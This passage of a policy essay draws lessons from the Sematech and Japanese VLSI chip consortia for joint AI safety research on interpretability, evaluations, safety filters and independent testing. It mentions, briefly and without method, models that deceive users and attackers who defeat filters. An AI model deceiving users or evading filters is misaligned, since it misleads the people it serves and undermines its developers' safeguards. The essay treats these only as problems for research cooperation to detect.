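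The other explanation is that members made less effort. A company can rely on its partners' work and do less itself. Competitors may also agree, openly or tacitly, to improve their products more slowly. Lower spending would raise short-run profits under this explanation too, so the profit figures are consistent with both.

*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) shows that the data cannot settle how Sematech affected innovation. Theory predicts less useful research overall if members can choose how much to contribute and rely on others for the rest, but more if they commit money jointly to maximise their combined profits. Sematech was a mixture of the two, because members paid fixed contributions to common projects while competing through their own research.

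Sharing can also raise spending. Two companies might each need the same expensive preliminary work before starting different projects. If they split its cost, both projects may become worth doing.

Flamm and Wang also found substantial errors in the published figures. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and one coefficient was 100 times too large. Some of the firms in the sample did not make chips. After correcting the data and adding more companies and years, Flamm and Wang still thought Sematech had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but their estimates were unstable and very uncertain.

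Sematech's members kept paying after the federal subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain sign that many members found it worthwhile. The payments are good evidence that members benefited, but members of a cartel would also pay to keep it going. Evidence that outsiders gained would be more reassuring, and one study that Flamm and Wang cite found that non-members' share prices seemed to benefit somewhat from Sematech's technical announcements.

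### From chips to AI safety

Interpretability research, which examines how a model's internal workings produce its answers, is the kind of AI safety work most like basic research. Developers could share a method for detecting deception inside a model without revealing their next product's release date. Developers also build similar systems, so one company's discovery should be useful to the others. The Japanese results give some reason to expect a joint interpretability laboratory to do well.

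Developing methods for evaluating models is partly basic research and partly measurement, and Sematech may be the better precedent for the measurement. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, a review of possible designs for a new consortium, describes Sematech as driven by metrology, the science of measurement. About 80 per cent of its research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, and its work led to standards for connecting equipment. Developers who wanted a common test for dangerous cyber capabilities would need similar agreement on procedures, and sooner, because models change faster than chip factories did.

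Safeguards built into products are closer to what developers compete on. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons but lets the model answer ordinary chemistry questions makes the model more attractive to customers, so a developer with an especially good filter may prefer to keep it to itself or contribute an older version. The developers could divide the work as the VLSI association did, by using a joint laboratory to study how attackers defeat filters and building their own filters separately.

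AI developers may gain less from a consortium than Japanese companies did. Sakakibara notes that Japanese researchers rarely moved to a competitor, so companies had few informal ways to learn from one another. AI researchers in California change employers often and take their general knowledge with them. But they can't freely take a former employer's confidential findings, which a consortium could allow its members to share.

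Duplication is also more valuable in safety testing than in chip manufacturing. Suppose a test finds 70 per cent of a model's dangerous faults. Two independent tests would together find 91 per cent, because the second would catch 70 per cent of the faults that the first missed. Replacing two developers' separate tests with a single shared one would save money but find only 70 per cent. A joint body could avoid this by sharing methods and results while leaving members to run separate tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models in 2025.

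None of these studies measured safety, and patents are a poor measure of it. A company cannot patent the discovery that its model deceives users, and it may keep a new safeguard secret instead of patenting it. A negative result, such as proof that a popular test misses an important fault, might save other developers from a serious mistake without producing a patent. Patents could also increase because joint research made models more powerful, even if it made them no safer.

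There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Japanese study with safety data, but an AI consortium could still collect better evidence about its own effects. Before it started, members could give an independent reviewer confidential records of their safety staff, their spending and the faults their tests found. If spending later fell while members found as many serious faults in comparable models, they had probably stopped duplicating work. If spending and the number of serious faults found both fell, the reviewer could give the members' older tests to an outside team to find out whether the models had become safer or the members were testing less thoroughly.
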